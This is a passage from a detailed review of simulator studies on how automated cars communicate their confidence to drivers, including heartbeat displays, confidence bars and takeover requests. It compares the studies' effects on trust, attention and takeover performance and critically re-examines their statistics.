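With a two-state symbol, the designer chooses how unsure the automation must be before the symbol appears. If the threshold is low, the symbol will often appear when nothing goes wrong, and drivers may learn to ignore it, but raising the threshold means that more failures will occur without a warning. With a scale, each driver can choose a threshold. One driver may look up when the scale drops to five bars, while another who is busy with an email may wait until it drops to three.

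A symbol also means different things in cars of different reliability. Suppose that it appears before 90% of failures, and also in 20% of the situations that the car goes on to handle. Over 100 situations, this gives:

| | More reliable car | Less reliable car |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 30 |
| Times the symbol appears | 27 | 41 |
| Appearances followed by a failure | 9 (33%) | 27 (66%) |
| Failures without the symbol | 1 | 3 |

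The same face precedes a failure one time in three in the first car and two times in three in the second. From the face alone, a driver can learn this difference only through experience. A graded scale could show it immediately if the automation's own estimate is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases.

A scale can also show a trend, whereas a symbol with a single threshold cannot show confidence falling before the symbol appears. Kunze describes work by McGuirl and Sarter on a system that advised pilots about ice forming on the aircraft. A line graph of the system's current and recent confidence improved the pilots' performance and trust calibration without demanding too much attention. A driver who sees a scale drop from six bars to three within a minute has reason to put the tablet down, even if a steady three bars would be acceptable.

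The drawback of the seven-bar scale is that drivers have to read it. A face that suddenly appears may catch the eye, but the loss of one bar is easy to miss. Both displays were in the instrument cluster, and Kunze objects that drivers had to look there to learn anything from either.

It is also unclear how many steps are worth showing. Kunze reports experiments by Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) in which people bought stocks using an aid that showed its uncertainty in 5, 7 or 13 steps. Finer steps led to better results, and the experiments did not establish an upper limit. But people choosing stocks on a screen have more time to read a display than drivers who are also doing a second task.

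### Many shades, three states

In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues asked 20 people what they thought of a much finer scale. A strip of lights above a tablet changed gradually between red, for low reliability, and green, for high. Participants did sums and memorised letters on the tablet while a simulated car drove at 108 km/h and overtook slower vehicles. Faltaous and colleagues place the car roughly between Levels 2 and 3.

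Sometimes the car failed to detect an oncoming vehicle and pulled out, and the participant had to brake. At other times it waited for a vehicle that did not exist, and the participant could accelerate. The car and the oncoming traffic both drove at 108 km/h, so the closing speed was 60 metres per second. In the foggy drive, with 200 metres of visibility, a participant could see an oncoming car at most 3.3 seconds before a collision, so an accurate display would be useful.

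The strip was accurate only part of the time. In training, and in short stretches between the main parts of the drive, the car failed more often when the strip was red and less often when it was green. In the main parts, the car failed in 3 of 10 encounters whatever the colour. Faltaous and colleagues had no group without the strip and reported opinions, not takeover times, so their study is evidence of what people wanted from a display but not of whether it made them safer.

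All 20 participants wanted a car to tell them how reliable it was, though 70% wanted this in risky situations. One said that with too much of this information, "I will not trust the car at all". Yet participants said they trusted the car more when the strip was in its reddish range. Faltaous and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the car, which handled 7 in 10 encounters, did better than people expected when they saw a red light.

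The finer steps were of little use, because seventy per cent of participants found it hard to tell the shades apart and saw only red, yellow or green. They blamed the demanding tablet task, and said the colour confused them because it changed every second. They took green to mean that all was well, yellow that a failure was possible, and red that they had to take over urgently. Red was meant to show only low reliability, so a driver who read it this way would take over even when the car might have managed. Faltaous and colleagues recommend a few clearly different colours for reliability, and sound or vibration for the takeover request, so that drivers cannot confuse the two.

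Participants also disliked having to look at the strip, although it sat just above the tablet they were working on. One said it was easier to look straight at the road "if I'm to shift my eyes anyway".

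## A graded uncertainty display and its cost to the secondary task

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues recorded drivers' glances separately at high and low uncertainty, since the total time drivers looked away could not show whether the seven-bar scale made their attention more efficient. They also measured how much worse drivers did on the secondary task. The article appeared online in November 2018 and in *Ergonomics* in 2019.

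Thirty-four drivers, with an average age of 31, used a fixed-base simulator of a car with conditional automation (Level 3). Seventeen had a display of the automation's uncertainty and 17 did not. Both groups got a takeover request when the automation failed, so the comparison tested whether the display helped beyond that alert.

### A heartbeat that quickened in fog

The display was an animated heartbeat in the instrument cluster, with the rate shown as a number beside it. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat over facial expressions because they wanted to show several levels of uncertainty, and small differences between expressions are hard to see. A faster heartbeat is also a familiar sign of stress, and they expected a human-like signal to raise trust.

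Fog set the rate, because water droplets scatter the pulses of a car's laser sensors. The heartbeat ran from 50 beats per minute, when drivers could see at least 1,006 metres, to 140, when they could see 91 metres or less. In between, the rate followed a straight line:

heartbeat = 140 − 90 × (visibility in metres − 91) ÷ 915

Every 305 metres of lost visibility added 30 beats, and the drive used levels of 50, 80, 110 and 140. The experimenters programmed both the fog and the heartbeat, so the display did not depend on the automation's own estimate, which could have been wrong.

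After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, which included emergency manoeuvres and a takeover request, each driver spent 20 minutes on a two-lane motorway at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). The car changed lanes and overtook by itself while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console. The driver tapped one side of the screen if a field of letters contained an S or a blue letter, and the other side if it contained neither.

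The automation failed once, near the end of the drive and in the thickest fog, when a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. Another car was overtaking on the right at 89 miles per hour, so the driver could not simply swerve. The takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would have hit the stopped vehicle, with a sound and a flashing red instrument cluster, and the automation switched off immediately. Kunze and colleagues used a single failure because real systems rarely fail and people are worse at detecting rare failures.

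The simulator software did not let drivers take over before the request, as Kunze explains in the thesis that reports the same experiment in more detail. Drivers who became worried in the fog could look up but could not take the wheel early, even though early takeover is one of the main responses a confidence display might prompt.

### Trust and tasks at each level of fog

The thesis reports how the two groups responded to the fog on average. During the drive, an experimenter asked participants to rate their trust as a percentage, but the thesis lists no trust ratings for the thickest fog.

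| Visibility | Heartbeat per minute | Trust without display | Trust with display | Tasks per minute without display | Tasks per minute with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 m | 140 | not listed | not listed | 27.5 | 14.4 |
| 396 m | 110 | 79% | 43% | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| 701 m | 80 | 72% | 63% | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| 1,006 m | 50 | 77% | 77% | 28.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups drove through the same fog, but only the drivers with the display responded to the fog. In Seppelt and Lee's rain drives, by contrast, many drivers switched off adaptive cruise control even without a display. Those drivers were steering, so they were looking at the rain, and they had experienced repeated failures in it. Drivers in the fog experiment were mostly looking at a tablet, and may not have known that fog affects a car's sensors. If so, telling them beforehand might have achieved some of what the heartbeat display did,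 but no group received only this explanation.

The trust ratings are weak evidence of calibration because drivers who see a number on the dashboard can match their percentage rating to it. The task scores are more convincing because nobody asked drivers to slow down when the heartbeat rose. All drivers met the fog in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have produced a trend, but the group without the display had the same drive and showed no trend.

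Drivers given the human-like heartbeat signal did not trust the car more than the other group did, even in the clearest conditions. In the 2013 study, a face showing uncertainty had raised trust. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a heartbeat is less recognisably human than a face.

Reported trust also explains only part of the change in behaviour. In the study's analysis, each percentage point of trust was associated with 0.064 more tasks per minute, so the fall in trust from 77% to 43% would account for a drop of about 2 tasks per minute. Drivers with the display solved 7 fewer tasks per minute at 396 metres than at 1,006 metres. They may have looked up because the displayed number rose, without first changing their overall judgement of the car.

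### What the display cost in clear conditions

In the thickest fog, drivers with the display solved about half as many tasks as those without it, which is the intended effect. But drivers with the display also solved 14% fewer tasks in clear conditions, when its heartbeat was at its lowest rate, and that loss is harder to justify.

Kunze and colleagues call this difference significant, but they report no separate test for the clearest condition. Their regression estimates a loss of 15.0 tasks per minute at zero visibility, which shrinks by 3.2 for every 1,000 feet (305 metres) the driver can see. At 3,300 feet, the estimated loss is 15.0 − 3.2 × 3.3, or about 4.4 tasks per minute. The significance test applies only to the 15.0 estimate, and nobody drove at zero visibility. A loss in clear conditions is plausible and agrees with the averages, but its size is uncertain.

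The eye-tracking data suggest that this happened because drivers with the display interrupted the search task more often to look at the road or the instruments. In a clear period shortly before the takeover, they looked about once every 4 seconds, compared with once every 9 seconds in the other group. Drivers face these interruptions throughout every clear journey but benefit from the display only when the automation fails.

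Over months of use, drivers may stop watching the display. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Large and colleagues in which drivers who used a visual uncertainty display for longer missed changes in it. If drivers stopped watching, their performance on the secondary task would recover, but the display would no longer prepare them for a failure.

### Where the attention came from and went

Kunze and colleagues compared two 40-second periods just before the takeover request, using eye-tracking data from 33 drivers. In the earlier period the road was clear and the heartbeat at 50. In the later one the fog was at its thickest and the heartbeat at 140. The thesis gives these average shares of time:

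| Area | Without display, clear | Without display, fog | With display, clear | With display, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10.2% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 34.4% |
| Heartbeat display | – | – | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| Other instruments | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Search task | 45.4% | 45.2% | 27.2% | 6.5% |
| Total recorded | 56.2% | 57.2% | 45.9% | 53.5% |

Drivers without the display barely changed where they looked. For drivers with it, the article reports that the share of time spent looking at the road rose by 0.219, at the display by 0.073 and at the other instruments by 0.009, while the share spent looking at the search task fell by 0.221. The averages in the table give slightly smaller changes. For every three extra seconds these drivers looked at the road, they looked at the display for one extra second.

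These gains add up to 0.301, but the loss is only 0.221, so 8% of the time came from somewhere that the article does not list. Kunze explains that the shares leave out saccades, the rapid eye movements from one point to the next, and fixations of 120 milliseconds or less. But the unrecorded time is about half of each period, which seems too much for saccades alone.

Drivers may have spent much of the unaccounted-for time looking at the tablet, where scanning letters involves many short fixations. The task scores support this. Looking at the tablet 6.5% of the time amounts to about 4 seconds per minute. Drivers with the display solved 14.4 tasks per minute in the thickest fog, which would leave about a quarter of a second for each. Either they had nearly abandoned the search task by the last 40 seconds, or the tracker missed much of the time they spent looking at the tablet. If the tracker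 missed it, the search task lost more attention than the published 0.221 indicates.

The increase in attention to the road does not depend on this, or on whether looking at the display counts as monitoring. In fog, drivers with the display looked at the road three times as much as those without it. They also looked at it slightly more in clear conditions, so they did not neglect the road when driving was easy, as the seven-bar scale might have led drivers to do. However, the baseline was low, since the comparison group watched the road only about a tenth of the time.

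According to the article, drivers looked at the display for 12.06% of the time before the request, a little above the average in the table. That is 4.8 seconds out of 40, during which they were watching neither the road nor the tablet. At Level 2, that time would come mostly out of supervising the car. The time drivers spend looking at the heartbeat display can vary with the uncertainty it shows. In a later experiment by Kunze, they looked at it 2% of the time at very low uncertainty and about 8% at the higher levels.

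### A wider margin, but no faster first response

The minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds with the display and 1.64 seconds without it. At 70 miles per hour, those times correspond to about 87 and 51 metres. The difference was significant (p = 0.032), but the estimate is imprecise because each driver made one takeover. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

When a driver in the next lane passed the stopped vehicle, the simulator wrongly recorded a time to collision of zero, so for drivers who changed lanes Kunze used the time to collision at the start of the lane change. This measures how early the driver began to avoid the stopped vehicle, not how close the driver came to the car overtaking on the right. A count of collisions would have helped show whether the earlier manoeuvres were safer, but neither the article nor the thesis gives one.

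Takeover time averaged 2.09 seconds with the display and 2.36 without, a difference that was not significant. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both groups from becoming drowsy. The fog may also explain the result. At 70 miles per hour, the car was 219 metres from the stopped vehicle when the takeover request came, and visibility was only 91 metres. If the simulated fog hid everything beyond that distance, a driver who did not slow down could not have seen the vehicle for another 4 seconds. Drivers in both groups would then have made their first input in response to the same alarm, before they could see why it had sounded.

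The display group acted only 0.27 seconds sooner on average, but had 1.12 seconds more margin. This suggests that the display mainly helped drivers after they first touched the controls, perhaps because they already knew something about the traffic.

A test halfway through the drive gives some support. The experimenters recreated the later takeover scene without the stopped vehicle, froze the simulation and asked four questions. The published proportions correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

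| Question | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Which lane are you in? | 8 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Are there other vehicles around you? | 10 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Where are they? | 7 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| How fast is the nearest one relative to you? | 8 of 17 | 9 of 17 |

Drivers with the display gave more correct answers overall (p = 0.037). But that p-value can be reached only by treating all 136 answers as independent, and each driver gave four. A driver who had been looking at the tablet would probably get several wrong, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Most of the gain also came from the two easiest questions. A driver has to know where the other cars are and how fast they are moving to change lanes safely, but the groups differed by only two drivers on the question about position and one on the question about speed.

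The article also reports that drivers swerved less sharply with the display. Their maximum lateral (sideways) acceleration averaged 1.64 metres per second squared with it and 2.45 without it, a significant difference. Kunze's thesis gives 2.02 and 2.28 for the same experiment, and the difference is not significant. The thesis describes removing one driver's value because it was recorded 15 seconds after the request, when the car had already passed the obstacle. That doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, because removing one value can change only one group's average, and both averages changed. Without an explanation, this result adds little to the case for the display.

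### More effort, but not clearly more workload

According to the abstract, the visual display significantly increased workload. But of the six seven-point ratings in a questionnaire based on the NASA Task Load Index, only effort differed significantly, averaging 5.53 with the display and 3.71 without it. The groups differed by at most about half a point on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance and frustration.

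The result for effort is unlikely to be due to chance from testing six items, because it remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. It is also consistent with the interviews, in which drivers particularly disliked having to keep checking the display. These findings suggest that the display made the drive more effortful, but the other five ratings do not support a general rise in workload.

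The cause of the extra effort is less clear. Drivers with the display also divided their attention between the tablet and the road more than the others did, which would be tiring even if the heartbeat took no time to read. Some of the effort may come from supervising the car properly. The display did not seem to alarm anyone. Frustration was almost the same in both groups, and the drivers' own heart rates did not follow the one on the dashboard.

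### A warning inside the display

Whenever the heartbeat's rate rose, the whole instrument cluster also turned red for half a second. Kunze and colleagues included this cue because even a driver who divides attention well can miss a change while looking elsewhere. The cue was in effect a discrete warning added to a continuous display, and the comparison group did not receive it.

The heartbeat rose from its lowest to its highest rate about 40 seconds before the takeover request, so a red cluster could have prompted drivers to look up in good time. The wider margin might be due as much to that warning as to the heartbeat. No failure had followed the earlier red cues, but there were so few that drivers had little chance to learn to ignore them.

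The red cue looked the same each time the heartbeat rate rose and did not appear when the rate fell, so drivers could not use it to distinguish a heartbeat of 80 from one of 110. Their trust and task scores still differed between those levels, which suggests that they were reading the heartbeat. A third group with only the red cue would have shown how much of the benefit at the takeover required the heartbeat.

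Such a group would also have helped to explain why the display hurt performance on the secondary task in clear conditions. The heartbeat was then at its minimum of 50 beats per minute, and the red cue appeared whenever it rose. Drivers could have relied on the cue instead of checking the heartbeat, yet they spent 4.5% of the clear period looking at the heartbeat. Perhaps they did not trust themselves to notice half a second of red on the dashboard while searching for letters on a tablet beside them. Kunze later tried a display that drivers could perceive without looking directly at it. They checked it less and reported less effort than with the heartbeat.

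## A confidence bar against a takeover request alone, including failures without warning

The heartbeat display included a warning, and no group received the warning alone. An experiment at the University of Iowa partly separated the effect of a confidence display from that of a warning. In *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) compared three groups of drivers, all of whom received a takeover request when the automation failed. One group had only the request, one also had a confidence bar, and one had the bar with a chime.

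The 60 drivers, aged 25 to 40, spent about 40 minutes on a simulated rural interstate at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h). The car steered and controlled its speed while they answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. The experimenters promised an extra 15 dollars for a good score but paid it to everyone. Gaspar and colleagues discuss both Level 2 and Level 3, but a driver busy with the quiz is hardly supervising the car as Level 2 requires. *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving* (Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022), the journal article on the experiment, calls the automation conditional (Level 3).

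### A bar like a battery gauge

The bar sat between the speedometer and the tachometer, under a green icon of a road. WTS International's *WTS Iowa Student Spotlight*, a profile of Shull, compares it to the battery indicator on a phone or laptop. It was full and green when the automation had high confidence that it could keep its lane, shorter and yellow when it began to lose track of a lane marking, and at its minimum and red when the driver had to take over. When the bar turned yellow, the right-hand line on the road icon also disappeared, and one group heard the chime. Everyone received the same takeover request, a red steering wheel with a warning sound.

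Each driver met six announced failures and two silent ones. Drivers with a bar also met four false alarms.

| | Announced failure | Silent failure | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 seconds | Bar turns yellow, with a chime in one group; the request-only group sees no change | No change on any display | Bar turns yellow, with a chime in one group |
| Next | Car drifts onto the right shoulder; takeover request; bar turns red | Car drifts just as far; no request; bar stays full | Bar returns to full; car stays in its lane |
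| If the driver does nothing | Simulator re-centres the car 6 seconds after the request | Simulator re-centres the car 5 seconds after the furthest point of the drift | Nothing happens |

A yellow bar led to a takeover request six times in ten. The bar never stayed yellow for more than 5 seconds, so drivers could wait to find out whether they would need to take over.

### Faster to look up, but not to steer

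Gaspar and colleagues timed three responses from the takeover request. Look-up time was how long the driver took to look up from the tablet. Takeover time was how long the driver took to regain control by steering, braking or pressing a button on the wheel. The third measure was the time to the first steering movement.

| Comparison | Looking up | Taking over | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar against request only | Faster with the bar (p = 0.018) | No p-value given | No significant difference |
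| Bar with chime against request only | Faster with the chime (p = 0.0004) | Faster with the chime (p = 0.0085) | No significant difference |
| Bar with chime against bar | No significant difference | Faster with the chime (p = 0.0026) | No significant difference |

Gaspar and colleagues plot the times but don't state the averages, and the p-values don't show how many seconds a driver gained. The takeover statistics are also hard to reconcile. The overall test of the three groups was barely significant (p = 0.047), but if the groups were equal in size and similarly spread, two pairs of groups that differed this much would give an overall p-value of about 0.005. Each driver made several takeovers, so one test may have been run on drivers and the other on individual takeovers. The same assumptions about size and spread imply that the bar-only group was slightly slower than the request-only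 group, although Gaspar and colleagues describe both bar groups as quicker.

Drivers who got only the request tended to have better steering times. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that drivers with a bar were better prepared, whereas the others grabbed the wheel by instinct. They also suggest that where drivers looked first made the difference. On video, drivers with a bar looked at the instrument panel after the request, which the researchers found encouraging because it meant that people were using the display. But by then the car was already running onto the shoulder, and the instrument panel could not show the driver how far to steer.

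This also limits what the faster takeovers show. A driver who presses the button has taken over, but the car returns to its lane only when the driver steers. Gaspar and colleagues planned to analyse how far the car strayed after the request, but they report neither those results nor any quiz scores. The experiment therefore shows that the displays affected when drivers responded, but not whether the displays improved their driving or lowered their quiz scores.

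### Few early takeovers, and less trust

Drivers took over before the request in 25 cases, or about 7% of the opportunities (60 drivers with six announced failures each). Even if all 25 came from drivers with a bar, and the groups were equal in size, those drivers still waited for the request about nine times in ten. Seppelt and Lee had found that drivers using adaptive cruise control with continuous information often acted before they had to, but those drivers were still steering. The Iowa drivers had a quiz to finish and could expect a request, and some completed a trivia question before responding to it.

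Gaspar and colleagues had expected the bar to raise trust. Instead, the request-only group reported more trust and comfort, and felt more at ease when handing control to the car. The researchers suggest that the bar groups' lower trust may have been better calibrated, since the system was imperfect. But the bar groups also saw four extra signs of trouble that came to nothing, so their lower trust could simply reflect irritation with these false alarms. Almost no one passed the test of behaviour that the silent failures provided.

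### When the bar stayed green

Gaspar and colleagues report that only one of the 60 drivers recovered the car before it corrected itself, and that driver did so in both silent failures. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, drivers looked up only after the car had jerked back into its lane. In seven of those 63, involving four drivers, the driver then took control, although the danger had passed. That leaves nearly half of the silent failures, in which drivers either never noticed the drift or saw it and did nothing.

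After the drive, the experimenters asked drivers how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, on a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely). The average answer was 3.88, close to the midpoint of 4. This average could come from a mixture of confident and doubtful drivers, but drivers with an even chance of taking over would have caught about 60 of the 120 failures.

The simulator may have made drivers less alert than they would be in a real car. It rescued them every time, and running onto a real shoulder would have shaken the car. But they met eight failures in 40 minutes, which should have given them more reason to watch than any production car does. They evidently did not learn from the first silent failure to watch for the second. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a similar result from another Level 3 simulator study. Drivers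 monitored more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended, and their trust fell at first but later recovered fully.

The drivers' inattention is less damning at Level 3 than it would be at Level 2, where noticing such a drift is their job.

The experiment could not show whether the full green bar made matters worse by reassuring people. Only one driver passed the test, so the bar groups could hardly have done worse than the request-only group. Researchers would need silent failures that a reasonable share of drivers catch. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) offers a way to grade such failures by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. Researchers could lengthen that time until some drivers noticed the failure, and then compare the displays.

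A confidence display might still help in a silent failure by making drivers look at the road more often in general. If a driver has 5 seconds to notice a drift, glancing at the road every 10 seconds gives an even chance of looking in time, and glancing every 5 seconds guarantees it. Kunze's heartbeat display did make drivers look up more often, even in clear conditions. If the Iowa bar had this effect, it was too weak to help its users in the silent failures.

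Another approach is to show what the car has detected, so that the driver can spot what is missing. According to a catalogue summary of *From awareness to intent* (2026), 48 drivers in a simulator tried displays projected onto their view of the road, some showing what the system detected and others what it planned to do. Both types improved takeovers, mainly because drivers understood the situation better. Showing the planned manoeuvre improved trust calibration more, while showing detected objects improved situation awareness more. Neither display depends on the automation detecting its own failure, but drivers benefit only if they are looking ahead, unlike the Iowa drivers, who were looking at a tablet.

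### Five seconds of notice

In an announced failure, the bar turned yellow 5 seconds before the takeover request, when the request-only group had no signal. The bar groups therefore had both a graded display and earlier notice, and the comparison with the request-only group cannot separate their effects.

Because Gaspar and colleagues timed responses from the request, the earlier notice alone could have shortened the measured times. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to finish a question and look up, and another 1.5 seconds to take control, the recorded response time is 3 seconds. A driver who has already looked up because of the chime records only 1.5 seconds. A plain beep 5 seconds before the request would have produced the same gain without a confidence bar.

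The request also came unusually late, when the car had almost left its lane. The lead time, meaning the time between a request and the event that makes it necessary, was close to zero in Iowa. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, from 2026, uses a lead time of 5 seconds, based on earlier evidence that this is enough to start a takeover. Kunze's heartbeat experiment used 7 seconds. The Iowa bar thus gave drivers about as much notice as an ordinary takeover request would have, while the comparison group got almost none.

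Lead time matters even when the display stays the same. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with a lead time of 3 seconds, but reacted most safely and were under the least strain with 7 seconds. In another study, by Shi and colleagues, drivers reacted best overall with 6 seconds. A fast response to a late signal may just mean that the driver had to hurry.

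Shull and colleagues describe the bar in the article as "3-stage" feedback, although Gaspar and colleagues had called it continuous in 2019. The lowest stage appeared with the takeover request, so the change from green to yellow was the only advance information drivers got. Until the request, the bar was much like the uncertain face of 2013. Drivers could not watch their safety margin shrink gradually, the way they could with Seppelt and Lee's triangle.

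Both bars turned yellow at the same moment, so unequal notice does not affect the comparison between the two bar groups, which differed only in the chime, a discrete warning. If the 2019 takeover times are right, the chime shortened takeovers, while the silent bar had no established effect on them. This is consistent with the drivers looking at a tablet. A fourth group with the chime but no bar would have shown whether the bar added anything to the chime.

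### A tablet that went dark

A second experiment in the same drives tested whether drivers would respond faster if the car switched off their quiz. It drew on the gap effect, a laboratory finding that people move their eyes to a new target sooner if whatever they are looking at disappears shortly before the target appears, ideally about 200 milliseconds before. For each driver, the tablet went black 300 milliseconds before the takeover request in three of the six announced failures and stayed on in the other three.

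Drivers looked up faster when the tablet went black (p = 0.0003). Part of that gain may again come from earlier notice, because the screen went black 300 milliseconds before the takeover request and timing started only at the request.

Yet the same drivers were slower to take over (p = 0.003). They were also slower to make their first steering movement, but that difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.076), although Gaspar and colleagues call it significant. On the video, several drivers looked confused or worried when the screen went black. Nobody had told them that it might, so they may have been thinking about the tablet instead of the car. An explanation beforehand might have prevented this.

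Blanking the tablet made the same drivers better at looking up but worse at taking over, so looking up is a poor substitute for taking over as a measure of success.

Shull's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Maintaining attention with enhanced human-machine interfaces in conditionally automated driving*, covers this research along with other experiments. It lists blanking the task among the measures that made drivers disengage the automation faster, which is the opposite of the 2019 result. The dissertation describes a set of studies on blanking, so a later one may have changed the conclusion.

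Shull also lists the bar with the chime among the measures that made drivers look back at the road sooner, but not among those that made them disengage the automation faster. A year earlier, the article concluded only that the combination "may improve" takeover performance compared with the bar alone or no feedback. The finding that drivers looked up sooner appears in both the report and the dissertation and is more secure. Faster takeover matters more for safety, but that finding has become less certain since 2019.

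### Comparisons with an earlier request

*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a study in Toronto, tested the takeover request more fairly. Its 36 drivers, aged 25 to 30, used a simulated Level 2 car and could do a visual task on a tablet at their own pace. Nineteen of them received a takeover request with a loud beep 6 seconds before a failure. The other 17 had a seven-level reliability display, adapted from the scale Helldin and colleagues used for driving in snow. When the reading fell below a red line, also 6 seconds before the failure, the scale turned orange and the same beep sounded. Both groups also drove without any display.

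Hopkins used two kinds of failure. In the predictable kind, the car approached an intersection and followed the outer line into a right-turn lane. Drivers had learned in training that this could happen, and they could see the intersection ahead. In the unpredictable kind, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason. Both displays signalled both kinds of failure, so failures came without warning only in the drives without a display.

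Both displays helped compared with no display. In the predictable failures, drivers with the reliability scale also appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly than drivers with only the takeover request. A drop on the scale may be most useful when the driver can look up and see the reason. On a straight, empty road, a driver who looks up sees nothing wrong and may go back to the tablet.

Giving both groups the same beep removed one advantage that the Iowa bar had, but the reliability scale still gave much longer notice. The scale fell to level 5 at 26 seconds before a failure, to level 4 at 20 seconds and to level 3 at 14 seconds. Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because every fall in the scale led to a failure and so gave drivers extra time to prepare. The experimenters also told drivers with the scale that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary,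 but told drivers with the request to take over when it appeared.

The benefit of earlier notice can look even larger when the comparison condition has no signal at all. Hopkins describes an experiment by Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp (2015) on adaptive cruise control (Level 1). Braking times after a failure were 4 seconds shorter on average with a bar that went from green through yellow to red than in a drive without the display, where drivers had to discover the failure themselves.

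A project at Safe-D, a transport research centre led by Virginia Tech, varied the type and complexity of the signal before a failure. Neither significantly affected driving performance, safety, the secondary task or bodily signs of workload. But drivers reacted substantially faster with any signal than with none. This suggests that having a signal matters more than its form, though the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the signals were equally good.

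Drivers can also benefit from staged notice that isn't based on a confidence estimate. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment with 32 drivers in a Level 3 car that had to hand over control at motorway exits, whose locations were known in advance. The experiment compared a single-stage request with a three-stage one that first informed the driver, then warned, and finally told the driver to take over. With the staged request, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload.

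The gains were largest among women and among drivers who began to take over only at the final stage. The second group resembles the Iowa drivers, most of whom waited for the request. Early stages can apparently prepare drivers who don't act on them.

In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) tested an uncertainty alert before a takeover request at Level 3. (Lars Kunze is not the Kunze who designed the heartbeat display.) Their 60 participants viewed simulated scenarios online, with different traffic and secondary tasks. With the alert, participants gave higher ratings for the amount of notice, their own preparedness and the effectiveness of the warning, and they better understood the reason for the takeover request. Switching away from a very distracting task became only slightly easier. The alert again came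 before the request, so the higher ratings for notice partly reflect the extra time participants were given.

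## Capability information, traffic information and requests to look at the road

To decide whether to step in, a driver has to know what the automation can handle and what the traffic is about to do. A confidence display covers only the automation. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, an article by He, Kanaan and Donmez that cites research up to 2020, tested both kinds of information in a simulated Level 2 car at the University of Toronto. The experiment compared three displays, each used by eight experienced drivers and eight novices. The 24 experienced drivers had held a full licence for at least eight years, and the 24 novices had held their first licence for less than three.

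### Three displays and eight conflicts

The basic display showed only whether adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping were on.

The second display, called TORAC, combined a takeover request (TOR) with information on automation capability (AC). Up to four green bars appeared to lie across the road ahead. Each stood for one way the car in front might slow down: braking at 0.4 g, 0.6 g or 0.8 g, or stopping instantly. Three bars meant the ACC, which could brake at no more than 0.3 g, had enough room to respond if the car in front braked at up to 0.8 g. If the car in front braked within the ACC's limits, the bars turned orange. If it braked too hard, they turned red, a brake icon appeared and three beeps sounded.

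The third display, STTORAC, had all of this plus surrounding traffic (ST) information, in a small diagram in the bottom right corner of the windshield. The diagram stayed on throughout the drive and showed the vehicles involved in a developing conflict, the conflict itself and the paths the vehicles might take.

Each driver faced eight conflicts that an attentive person could see coming. In one type, a chain of four vehicles ahead caught up with a slow tractor and braked one after another. The cues were the tractor, the shrinking gaps and the brake lights further up the chain. Drivers had about 37 seconds between the first cue and the braking of the car directly ahead. In the other types they had about 10 to 13 seconds. The ACC could handle half of the conflicts. In the rest, the driver had to take over or change the ACC's settings to avoid a collision. The takeover request came only once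 the conflict had begun, for instance when the brake lights of the car directly ahead came on.

Drivers could also search lists of phrases on a touchscreen, at their own pace.

### Less anticipation with TORAC, more with STTORAC

In the study by He and colleagues, a driver counted as having anticipated a conflict if they looked at a cue and then, before the conflict began, either acted (for example, by slowing down) or visibly prepared to act (for example, by moving a foot towards the brake). Minimum gap time is the shortest time headway during the conflict.

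| Measure | TORAC against basic display | STTORAC against basic display | STTORAC against TORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipating a conflict | 3.8 times lower (p = 0.009) | 2.6 times higher (p = 0.007) | 9.8 times higher (p < 0.0001) |
| First glance at a cue | Later (p = 0.006) | No significant difference | Earlier (p < 0.0001) |
| Share of time looking at cues | Lower (p = 0.002) | No significant difference | Higher (p < 0.0001) |
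| Share of time looking at the touchscreen once a cue was visible | Higher (p = 0.004) | Lower (p = 0.003) | Lower (p < 0.0001) |
| Minimum gap time when the driver had to act | Longer (p = 0.046) | Longer (p < 0.0001) | Longer (p = 0.03) |
| Minimum gap time when the ACC could cope | Shorter (p = 0.008) | No significant difference | Longer (p = 0.01) |
| Trust, on a 7-point scale | 1.59 higher (p = 0.0006) | 0.94 higher (p = 0.03) | No significant difference |

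Odds ratios make differences in probability look larger than they are. If drivers with the basic display anticipated 20% of conflicts, these ratios would mean that drivers with TORAC anticipated about 6% and drivers with STTORAC about 39%.

None of the 16 drivers with TORAC acted early in any of their 128 conflicts. Drivers with STTORAC did not act early significantly more often than drivers with the basic display, so most of their advantage probably came from getting ready to act.

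Three raters judged anticipation from video without strict criteria. They did not know how experienced each driver was, but the video of the road ahead probably showed them which display the driver had. The eye-tracking results, which don't depend on the raters' judgement, also show that drivers with TORAC paid less attention to the cues.

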